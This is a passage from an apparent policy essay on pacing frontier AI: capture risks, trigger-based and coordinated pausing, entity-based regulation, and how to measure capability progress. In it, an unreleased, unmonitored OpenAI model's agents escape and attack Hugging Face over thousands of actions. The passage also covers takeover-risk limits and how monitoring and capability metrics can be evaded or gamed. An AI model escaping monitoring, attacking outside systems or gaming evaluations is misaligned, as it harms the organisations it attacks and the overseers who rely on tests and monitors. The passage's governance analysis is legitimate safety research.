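A short timetable makes capture easier because the largest companies have already prepared. Anthropic had bill text to hand out. In mid-September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). A small developer that first hears of a proposal when officials announce it has little chance of changing it within 60 days.

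Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the smaller developers' case in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which Cohere published the day after Amodei's essay. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them, an arrangement he calls a cartel. His best precedent is credit rating. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating firms official status without publishing criteria for how others could earn it. By Gomez's account, there were still only three such firms 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. The issuers they graded also paid their fees, which is a fair warning about evaluators who depend on AI companies.

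Gomez has commercial interests too, though they don't make the rating-agency example wrong. Cohere sells AI to banks and defence ministries, and he has called renting AI from foreign providers a national security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*).

Smaller and open-source developers have a related fear about the June framework. It seems to leave out open-weight models, so their makers face fewer hurdles, but customers may prefer closed models that the government has in effect approved.

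Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. In a post reproduced by The Code, he notes that California's SB 53 exempts companies below $500 million, and that Anthropic has argued for stricter tests on frontier models than on weaker ones. Anthropic would prefer a form of pacing that restrains only the very best models and doesn't restrict those catching up. Jack Clark gave Sacks a similar answer in 2025, saying that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder.

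These exemptions deal with much of the cost objection, although Frazier notes that startups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them. The cartel charge is weaker than it sounds, because when an ordinary cartel restricts its output to raise prices, outsiders who keep producing usually gain unless the cartel can also shut them out. If a slowdown bound only the leaders, Cohere could use the time to catch up. It would have more to fear from a licence or a list of approved models that excluded newcomers.

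Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that AI companies could sustain a cartel when they compete so fiercely, and notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does not want to join one. The same rivalry would make a voluntary slowdown hard to sustain.

Anthropic's sincerity matters less than either side suggests, because even a sincere company can write rules that suit it. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern.

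Taking years might not prevent capture either. A large company can pay lobbyists throughout a long legislative fight, while a startup may run out of money before it ends. Erickson's own example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, never approved a new major airline in 40 years. That example and the rating agencies both suggest that the greater danger is a closed list that nobody reopens. Published entry criteria and regular reviews would help prevent that on either timetable.

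Not all critics of self-regulation want to leave things as they are. Karpf calls the present race between barely regulated companies a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. Hanley and Rao reject the antitrust exemption but propose a structure for safety talks until the federal government offers real leadership.

### How fast a model reaches the world

A new model changes little until people use it, and organisations can take years to change how they work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The paper compares AI to electricity and the internet, which both took time to transform society.

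Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the idea in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November, when they announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

Medicine is the main example. AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. If much of the economy works like this, governments have more time to write rules for AI in hospitals or law firms than they would if adoption kept pace with model releases.

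That inference supports a slower build, but the three researchers shouldn't be counted as opponents of a deadline. They criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, and they treat a bottleneck as the starting point for analysis. In medicine, they ask whether regulators could speed up drug testing. They call for serious institutional reform and describe resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, as the most neglected defence. Both would take a long time to achieve, which is a reason to begin early.

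Slow adoption offers little protection against cyberattack, because one person with access to a capable model can do harm the same day, without procurement or staff training. In the Hugging Face attack, nobody outside OpenAI had adopted the model, since OpenAI never intended to release it. Its agents still carried out 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Thousands of failed attempts hid the successful route, and investigators found it impractical to reconstruct the attempts by hand.

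Slow adoption can make this danger worse, because a defence works only once the organisations at risk have installed it. Attackers can use a new release immediately, while hospitals and water companies take months to update their software. Gomez objects to the big companies' plans but agrees that cyber offence is getting cheaper faster than defences are improving.

Some defenders do move quickly. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model, GLM 5.2, to help fend off the attack. But it is an AI company whose engineers already knew how to run such a model, and most potential victims don't have that expertise. The diffusion argument therefore supports letting legislators take their time on AI in medicine or legal services, but it is hardly a reason to delay a contact channel or a clearinghouse for software flaws.

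Automated AI research could also escape the usual delays, because the company that builds a model is its first user, but the evidence on this is less settled. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously and are testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended research and its performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly.

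Much of the work of building a model, such as making training code run faster, is easy to check, so progress inside a company could accelerate before its agents can write a good paper. The three researchers plan to repeat their tests regularly with better models to get early warning if that gap begins to close.

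## The case for triggers and preparation instead of a date

Supporters of the third position would prepare the powers, staff and tools in advance and use them when a trigger is met, rather than on a set date. They argue that nobody knows when a dangerous capability will appear, so any date chosen now will probably be too early or too late. They also think an early warning is useful only if someone has already decided what to do about it.

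Differences among forecasts show why triggers appeal to people more than a fixed date. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), members of the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed AI forecasts, estimate when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median estimates range from 2027 to 2030. A rule that took effect in mid-2027 could come three years before that point or several months after it.

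Winter and Bullock make the general case for preparation in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well later, with expert institutions, flexible legal powers and access to information about frontier models. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, so even people who doubt the dangers might accept the plan. Winter and Bullock want this work to start now because institutions take a long time to build, and they expect governments that start "only once risks and benefits are unmistakable" to act too late for a proportionate response. This puts them closer to people who want a deadline than it first appears.

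### From a measurement to an action

A trigger needs a measure that tracks the danger and is hard to manipulate. OpenAI's Pachocki proposed "common limits" in November 2026 and suggested basing them on pretraining loss, among other measurements. Pretraining loss shows how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make a model much better at hacking without changing its loss at all. Anthropic has published other figures that might work, including how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents.

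If the threshold is too low, companies will stop work over false alarms and soon learn to ignore them, and if it is too high, the danger will arrive before the trigger is met. A numerical limit can also be much looser than it sounds. For example, the AI Futures Project suggests limiting each company to a 1% risk per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. If three companies each ran that risk, the chance of a takeover would reach about 40% within 17 months. The group knows this is enormous by aviation standards, but its illustrative figure for an unrestrained race is 75%.

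Each trigger also needs a specified action and a named person to take it. "Stop training this model and tell the other developers within 24 hours" leaves less to argue about on the day than "respond appropriately." If the action is a pause, the conditions for resuming should be agreed in advance, because without them the pause is hard to accept beforehand and hard to end once it starts.

Finally, the people involved have to try out the agreement. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pilot a rule requiring them to use 5% to 20% of their computing power for safety research and publish the results, partly because nobody yet knows how much they could safely publish. A rehearsal would also reveal more ordinary problems, such as an official who can't be reached at the weekend or a company whose lawyers interpret the agreement differently.

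### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, gives an early worked example of this approach. In their scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or developing biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models. Other developers hear of the failure and pause their own similar work. The first developer then contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest setting higher than the one that caused the pause.

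A company that finds a danger can admit it without falling behind its competitors, because they pause too. This depends on the others stopping, and Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get them to do so.

| Version | What makes companies pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The developers together |
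| Mutual auditor | A contract with one shared auditor | The auditor |
| Pausing requirement | A law, with fines | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett thought a shared auditor would best balance what would be good for society with what companies might accept. It would run the same tests on everyone, so companies would have less opportunity to arrange tests that their own models could pass. Several auditors would be easier to agree on, but a company that had fallen behind might then welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up. They also worried that an agreement among competitors to stop work might violate antitrust law. Three years later, consumers sued over the industry's talk of slowing down.

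The proposal leaves open the danger threshold and which models count as "similar". These are its hardest parts, and without them an auditor wouldn't know when to call a pause or whom to contact.

Companies have since put about half of the idea into practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the safety frameworks in which some developers name intolerable capabilities in advance and explain how test results affect their decisions. But each framework covers only one company and doesn't commit its rivals to anything. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). A rival's dangerous model could therefore be a reason for OpenAI to go ahead, whereas under coordinated pausing it is a reason to stop.

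### OpenAI reaches its own threshold

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, several outside experts thought its models might have reached the "critical" level in its framework, at which it had promised to pause development. OpenAI had not confirmed by the end of the month that they had reached that level, according to Fortune.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found a critical cybersecurity risk in Astra, an unreleased model that it said had played no part in the attack. OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety. It stopped reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

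So a trigger can make a company stop valuable work even when no law requires it, which is better evidence for the third position than any proposal. But the warning can come late. OpenAI had never monitored the model that escaped, so its behaviour became known through an attack on other companies. OpenAI now requires closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% more computing power. Triggers depend on this kind of resource-intensive routine monitoring, and it has to be running before anything goes wrong.

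OpenAI also decided for itself whether its models had crossed the line. Outside experts thought the models in the attack had, but the company applied the line to a different model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that the company was also rewriting the framework just as its models approached the highest thresholds. The rewrite may be justified, since much of the document dates from 2023, when people could only guess what dangerous models would look like. Still, a promise to pause is worth less if the company that made it can change the conditions when they are about to apply.

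Outside measurement doesn't always settle such disputes. The evaluator METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what it showed overall. A trigger requires a yes-or-no judgement based on this kind of evidence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

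A threshold set by the government would at least be harder for a company to rewrite, but outsiders can't check one that the government keeps secret, as it did with the June order's framework.

The companies could handle disputed measurements by deciding in advance whose finding applies until the dispute is settled. For example, they could agree to a 14-day pause whenever two independent evaluators find that a trigger has been met, and the developer could use those days to try to prove them wrong. A developer would then lose two weeks to a false alarm, about as much time as OpenAI lost in its first pause.

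### Covering companies instead of models

Capability triggers also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring regulation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises this problem and proposes regulating the companies that build frontier models, whatever their latest model can do. Its sample wording would apply the law to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

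A law with a spending threshold would need changing much less often, because the companies at the frontier and their budgets change more slowly than their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare it with California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. That bill's threshold relied on the computing power used in training. That September, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that did better than many frontier models in mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Under a spending threshold, OpenAI would have had the same duties before and after the release.

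A company could report at regular intervals on the dangerous capabilities it had found and the tests it had run, and separately before any decision likely to bring a large jump in capability. Nobody would then have to decide what counts as a new model. The rules could also cover problems that no test of a model would reveal, such as poor protection of secret algorithms or a failure to vet new employees.

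Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and employment law already deal with similar tricks, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. They don't have a comparable answer for the possibility that dangerous capabilities spread to developers who spend far less than $1 billion. That could happen fairly soon if Hassabis is right about open-source models.

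A spending threshold also can't determine when to stop a training run. It works best as the base for a capability trigger, because it determines who must keep testing and reporting when nothing alarming is happening. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that clear evidence of a very dangerous capability might justify extra requirements, but would write such triggers cautiously while experts still disagree about what to look for.

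### What could be ready in months

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published 23 recommendations in August 2026 on preparing for AI that automates AI research. The recommendations were a response to the employees' July statement on pacing, which the institute found vague. The institute defines pacing as an "if-then" arrangement in which experts would identify the automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for it. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power towards safety research or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The institute doesn't think current conditions justify this, but it wants the plans ready.

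Five of the institute's recommendations matter most for timing. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would write guidelines that set the thresholds, the actions that follow and how much human oversight automated research needs. This requires consultation but no new law, so a first version could probably be ready within months. The institute thinks much of the benefit would come from making officials and companies plan together for the aftermath of a sudden jump in capabilities.

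Small prizes for verification technology could also start within months. A 2010 law already lets federal agencies run such competitions with private money, and the organisers would only have to specify a problem and pay whoever solved it. Solutions may take longer, because by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on technical ways to verify how others use their AI computers.

Intelligence agencies could start mapping large computing sites abroad even sooner, using satellites, informants and records of chip sales. The institute sees this as a fallback in case governments need an agreement before the better technology exists.

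Its other two proposals depend on Congress. One would give CAISI at least $84 million a year, enough for 184 staff under an earlier plan by the institute. Even if Congress approved the money, the centre would have to recruit people whom AI companies also want to hire. The other proposal is a transparency law that covers models used inside companies. The institute says neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack, so a trigger based on incidents could fail because nobody had to report one.

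Guidelines could refer to things nobody can measure. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology made this criticism of OpenAI's plan for federal law. It said the necessary evaluation methods, metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control, and a body of certified assessors did not yet exist, and it expected them to take several years to build. CAISI's guidelines would have the same problem, so officials could publish a threshold by the spring of 2027 and still have no reliable way to tell whether a company had crossed it.

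Better defences can make up for some of this, because a society that can withstand more can set its thresholds higher. But the Institute for Progress's own timeline for strengthening them is a matter of months, though it comes from a forecast rather than a government deadline. In August the institute estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy models with Mythos's abilities by the end of 2026, which left about four months to strengthen American cybersecurity.

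### Acting before the preparations are finished

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down today, "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time", but that preparation would make this work better and with fewer drawbacks. The simplest version is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A less drastic version would reserve 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The group also suggests letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Its preferred system, in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk, would need the most preparation.

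A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post objected that no law lets anyone do this. The two obvious candidates are weak. The Supreme Court has read the president's emergency economic powers narrowly, ruling six to three that they don't authorise peacetime tariffs. The Defense Production Act exists to make factories produce more, so using it to make data centres do less would reverse its purpose. An ordinary federal rule takes 12 to 24 months, and the reader estimated that a new statute and the rules under it would take four to six years.

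Other readers replied that Congress had passed emergency laws within days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the COVID-19 pandemic. They added that the executive branch had already given AI companies orders in 2026 without waiting for a new law. The overnight freeze on Anthropic's models in June partly supports their argument. But that was an export-control order, and telling a company how to use its own computers within the United States goes considerably further.

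The AI Futures Project concedes that some of its options, including an agency that could compel audits, may need Congress. Its claim is most believable for a short emergency pause that companies choose not to fight, and much less so for quotas that auditors would have to check from inside the companies for years. METR's access at Anthropic is voluntary, and a company could withdraw such access as soon as an audit threatened its training plans.

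A proposal called "the scramble" assumes that the government will have to improvise anyway. In this scenario, a president becomes alarmed about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and summons the heads of the AI companies. Officials would have two to four weeks to reach an interim deal, which would give them about three more months. Companies would sign a voluntary charter, the United States would negotiate with China, and both countries would restrict the few data centres able to train an AI that could improve itself without limit. Spies, satellites and inspectors, which governments already trust, would check compliance. Meanwhile, a crash programme would develop the tools for a lasting agreement.

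The Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days, is a useful but imperfect model. In 1962 photographs could show missile sites under construction. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but they can't easily show whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers. Assembling the American companies looks easier. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a voluntary accord that President Trump published on 29 September.

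The scramble proposal would also give priority now to inspection procedures, briefing papers and thinking about how to bargain with China, and leave elaborate hardware until a crisis brings in money and talent. The Institute for Progress wants hardware work to begin immediately. Its approach looks safer, because a frightened government can find billions of dollars in a week but would still need time to test the devices. Briefing papers are cheap enough that there is little reason to choose between them and the hardware.

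### A date for the preparation

Preparation without a date may never happen. Something will always be more urgent than planning for an event that hasn't occurred, and without a deadline, officials don't have to explain a delay. The AI Futures Project sees a similar danger in waiting for a milestone before slowing down. The government might change its mind in the meantime, or experts might not agree that AI had reached the milestone until it had passed more dangerous ones. Although the project's members disagree about whether to slow AI sharply now, they all want moderate pilots to start immediately.

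Setting a deadline for the preparation would combine much of the two views. Governments and companies could agree to choose a provisional measure and threshold within months, name the people who would act, and draft any bill they would need by the same date. Those people would still use their powers only once the trigger was met. This would give people who expect the danger in 2027 an early mechanism without requiring those who expect it in 2035 to slow anything down before the evidence changed.

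Agencies met the June order's deadline by finishing a document, and a deadline for "a trigger framework" could easily produce another. A required rehearsal would be harder to fake. Evaluators could send a mock test result to the companies and CAISI on an unannounced day, and observers could record how long someone with authority took to order a pause. If nobody had that authority, Congress would find out while there was still time to grant it.

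People who believe that models have already crossed the line will object to this compromise because they will see no point in months of rehearsal. Those who distrust the government will worry that officials will find uses for any power they have ready, though an expiry date on the powers would answer part of that worry. Nobody can schedule the invention of verification technology, but the prizes and the mapping of data centres could start on a fixed date.

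## Whether announcements measure the pace that matters

How soon anyone would need these preparations depends on how fast frontier models are improving. People who want a deadline of months often point to announcements, the most visible sign of progress. Counting announcements overstates how often the best public model changes, because a company can announce a model that is no better than its rivals' best. It also misses models that companies keep secret, which could be much better than the public ones.

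### One year, five counts

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 67 flagship releases by seven companies between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap between them fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. If that trend continued, a new frontier model would appear every day by about 2029.

Segreto then attributes much of the apparent speed-up to more companies joining the race. When eight of them each release something every month or two, the combined stream looks almost daily. Anthropic's own average gap between releases was 29 days in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's was 35. Anthropic's had roughly halved twice since 2024, while OpenAI's had halved once and then shrunk by about a third. The speed-up is therefore real at these two companies, although Google's gap widened in 2026. Some of the rest comes from companies releasing improvements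 in small steps instead of saving them for a big annual model, a change they can make only once.

The pace of releases in a single year can look fast or fairly slow, depending on what counts as a release. Epoch AI's dated table of scores on its Capabilities Index allows two more counts for 2025, one of every model in the table and one of only those that set a record.

| What counts as a release in 2025 | Average gap |
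|---|---|
| Any of the 55 or more models that Epoch AI scored | Under 7 days |
| A flagship from any of Segreto's seven companies | 14 days |
| An OpenAI flagship | 52 days |
| An Anthropic flagship | 55 days |
| A record on Epoch AI's index | 56 days |

Segreto's industry figure for early 2026 is similar whether calculated as a mean (8 days) or a median (7 days). For a single company, the two can differ greatly. If a developer releases three models three days apart and the next one 90 days later, its median gap is 3 days and its mean gap is 32.

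Variants complicate the count of releases further. Anthropic put Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 through the later stages of training in the same batch, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the charts that Kaplan published in December. Counting product names would give four releases. Segreto counts a family once if its members come out on the same day, but Opus 5.5 came out in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so the batch would still count at least twice under that rule.

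Those charts also allow a rough check on Segreto's figure for Anthropic. 机器之心 picks out five released models from 2026: Mythos Preview in April, Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in August, Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. That is one every seven or eight weeks, about half as often as Segreto's count suggests. Both can be right, because 机器之心's list leaves out Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Companies time model releases partly for marketing reasons, as Segreto says. The number of releases still matters to whoever has to review each model, but it is weak evidence of how quickly the danger is growing.

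### Twice the releases, the same number of records

Record changes are a better test of pace than announcements. Segreto's count of flagship releases doubled from 12 in 2024 to 24 in 2025, but the record in Epoch AI's table changed six times in each year, if same-day releases count once. The leading score rose by about 16 points in 2024 and about 12 in 2025, so progress on this index was, if anything, slower in the year with more releases.

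Even so, leads have become short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of 8 July reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and that the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, against 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). OpenAI had still not released Astra in mid-August, so Astra led for less than three months.

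Some records are close to ties. GPT-5 Pro took the record from GPT-5 in October 2025 by a third of a point, but the plausible range for its score was more than four points wide. Epoch AI now also estimates the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gives Astra a 99% chance of being better than Claude Fable 5.1 but only 72% against Claude Opus 5.5, and in October Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described Astra and Opus 5.5 as sharing the top spot. A treaty or law triggered by a new record would need to specify how certain it must be that the new model is better.

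The figures for 2026 give more support to the argument for speed. The best score rose 20 points, from 154 in November 2025 to 174 a year later. Epoch AI changed its method during that time, but this moved the scores of strong models by only about one point on average. Fable 5.2 also scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models, though Bogaart and colleagues warn that it is just one data point. The argument for speed can therefore rest on the rise in the best score, regardless of how the number of releases changed.

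One model can matter more than dozens of others. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, and by June its partners were using it to find and fix serious software flaws. That month, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 such flaws, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos, according to Epoch AI. The timing doesn't prove that Mythos caused the increase, but counting announcements would not have distinguished April from any other busy month.

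Tracking record changes can also miss an open-weight model that sets no record but puts a dangerous ability in many more hands. Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight model in October scored about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. In an offline experiment, Epoch AI's researchers then had one open-weight model, GLM 5.3, attack the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. It broke into six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each, but failed against Chrome.

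When a model sets a record, someone worried about misuse could therefore expect the same ability to be freely available within about seven months. That deadline would be the same if companies announced half as many models.

### How Epoch AI tested for acceleration

A faster rise in 2026 could be a short burst, a lasting change of speed or part of a curve that keeps getting steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, is the most careful attempt to separate these possibilities. It covers four measures:

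- **The Epoch Capabilities Index**, extended back to March 2022.
- **METR's time horizon**, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time.
- **A mathematics index** built from several tests.
- **WeirdML V2**, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

The mathematics index, for example, uses such a scale to compare models that took different tests. It gives each model an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a value a for how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that a model answers correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Epoch AI then rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150.

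The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t is the time in years.

| Curve | Formula | What it means for progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | One constant speed |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and speed |
| Piecewise line | One line, with at most one bend | The speed may change once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Gentle acceleration |
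| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Compounding acceleration |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score heads for infinity at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit old data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data not used to fit them. The researchers fitted each curve to results up to a cutoff, predicted later results, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the process. They scored the curves mainly by their error over the six months after each cutoff. They also removed single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the data, to check whether the same curve still performed best.

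More frequent releases can look like faster progress even when the underlying research has not sped up. Suppose a company's research improves by 12 points a year. If it releases one model a year, its best public model is on average 6 points behind its research. If it switches to monthly releases, the average gap drops to half a point. During the switch, outsiders see an extra gain of 5.5 points that comes only from the new schedule.

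As a correction, Epoch AI drew a straight line from each record score to the next and read off a value for every day. This treats progress as building up between releases, whereas carrying the old score forward would show no progress and then a sudden jump. The researchers also weighted some error scores by days, so that a month with ten releases didn't count ten times as much as a month with one. Their broad conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with records only, with the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or with the best score available each day.

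Progress sped up on three of the four measures. The best description overall separated reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, from the others. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, didn't accelerate, and a single line fitted it best. This may be because companies haven't aimed their recent training at tasks with so few attempts and no tools. But WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change could easily have gone undetected.

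The study supports the claim that AI began improving faster in 2024. It doesn't show that the acceleration is still going on, because the best fit was two straight lines, which implies a single increase in speed, and several steeper curves fit almost as well. The difference matters to a legislature planning three years ahead. If the straight line holds, progress will continue at the new rate over those years, but if the trend is a hyperbola, AI could improve far more than that before a law passes.

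Epoch AI also cautions that the three measures that show acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately targeted these fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have accelerated as much in negotiation, medical judgement or planning a biological attack.

Later evidence from METR supports the same conclusion. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models kept improving exponentially on some abilities but remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

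Measurements of AI capabilities are getting less precise as the stakes rise. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would manage software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. Anthropic then released Opus 4.6, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate rose from about 5 hours for the older model to about 12 for the new one. In March, Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast had been much too conservative. But METR had few tasks long enough to test Opus 4.6 properly, so the plausible range ran from 5.3 hours to 66. That range includes both almost no improvement over Opus 4.5 and a model already past Cotra's forecast for December.

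### Models that nobody outside can use

All of these studies measure models that outsiders can test. The charts of Anthropic's internal figures that Kaplan published on 4 December included three models the company had never released. Their scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, which gives somewhat different numbers from the public one.

| Anthropic model | Date in 2026 | Released? | Score |
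|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | Yes | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | Yes | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | No | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Yes | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | No | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | Yes | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | No | 186.3 |

By September, Anthropic had a model that scored higher than the one it used to set the public record on 9 November. More than nine weeks after the end of September, Anthropic still hadn't released anything as strong. The newest internal model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, a larger gap than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Kaplan confirmed that it was the most capable model Anthropic was using internally.

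OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November. It predicts the company's own code better than GPT-6.2 Astra does, but Anthropic had no capability score for it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's index, though Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in their public versions and its own models in their best internal set-up.

A review that begins when a company submits a model for release would have missed the September model, even though a company's staff and agents can use an internal model for months. Nobody could have set a sensible deadline for dealing with accidents or automated research by watching announcements.

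Outsiders have some evidence of the pace inside AI companies. After three months at Anthropic, METR's evaluators concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its extensive use of AI. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes that finding and two others. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August.

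Spending on agents could rise sevenfold without research going any faster. METR's doubling is much better evidence, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted details that it said could speed up other developers. The public therefore knows least about the measure most relevant to a deadline. Regular reports from embedded evaluators would help more than any new count of releases.

### Choosing a measure of pace

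Kaplan published the figures in reply to Pachocki, who had released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss on 22 November along with the proposal for common limits. Loss is useful here because it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't reach a ceiling as ordinary tests do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins, so a company could get its warning early.

Loss also gives a strange picture of past progress. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, and o3's was barely lower at 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than any of them, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan treats loss as a rough floor on what a model can do, but not as a ceiling.

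The opposite mismatch can also occur. METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but found no equivalent acceleration in capability scores. Researchers haven't agreed on why, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Progress over the last year therefore looks much faster when measured by loss than by capability scores. Companies also measure loss on their own data, so their figures can't be compared.

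Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. For example, the company could change how training winds down and still end up with an equally good product after reinforcement learning. To look weak on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie.

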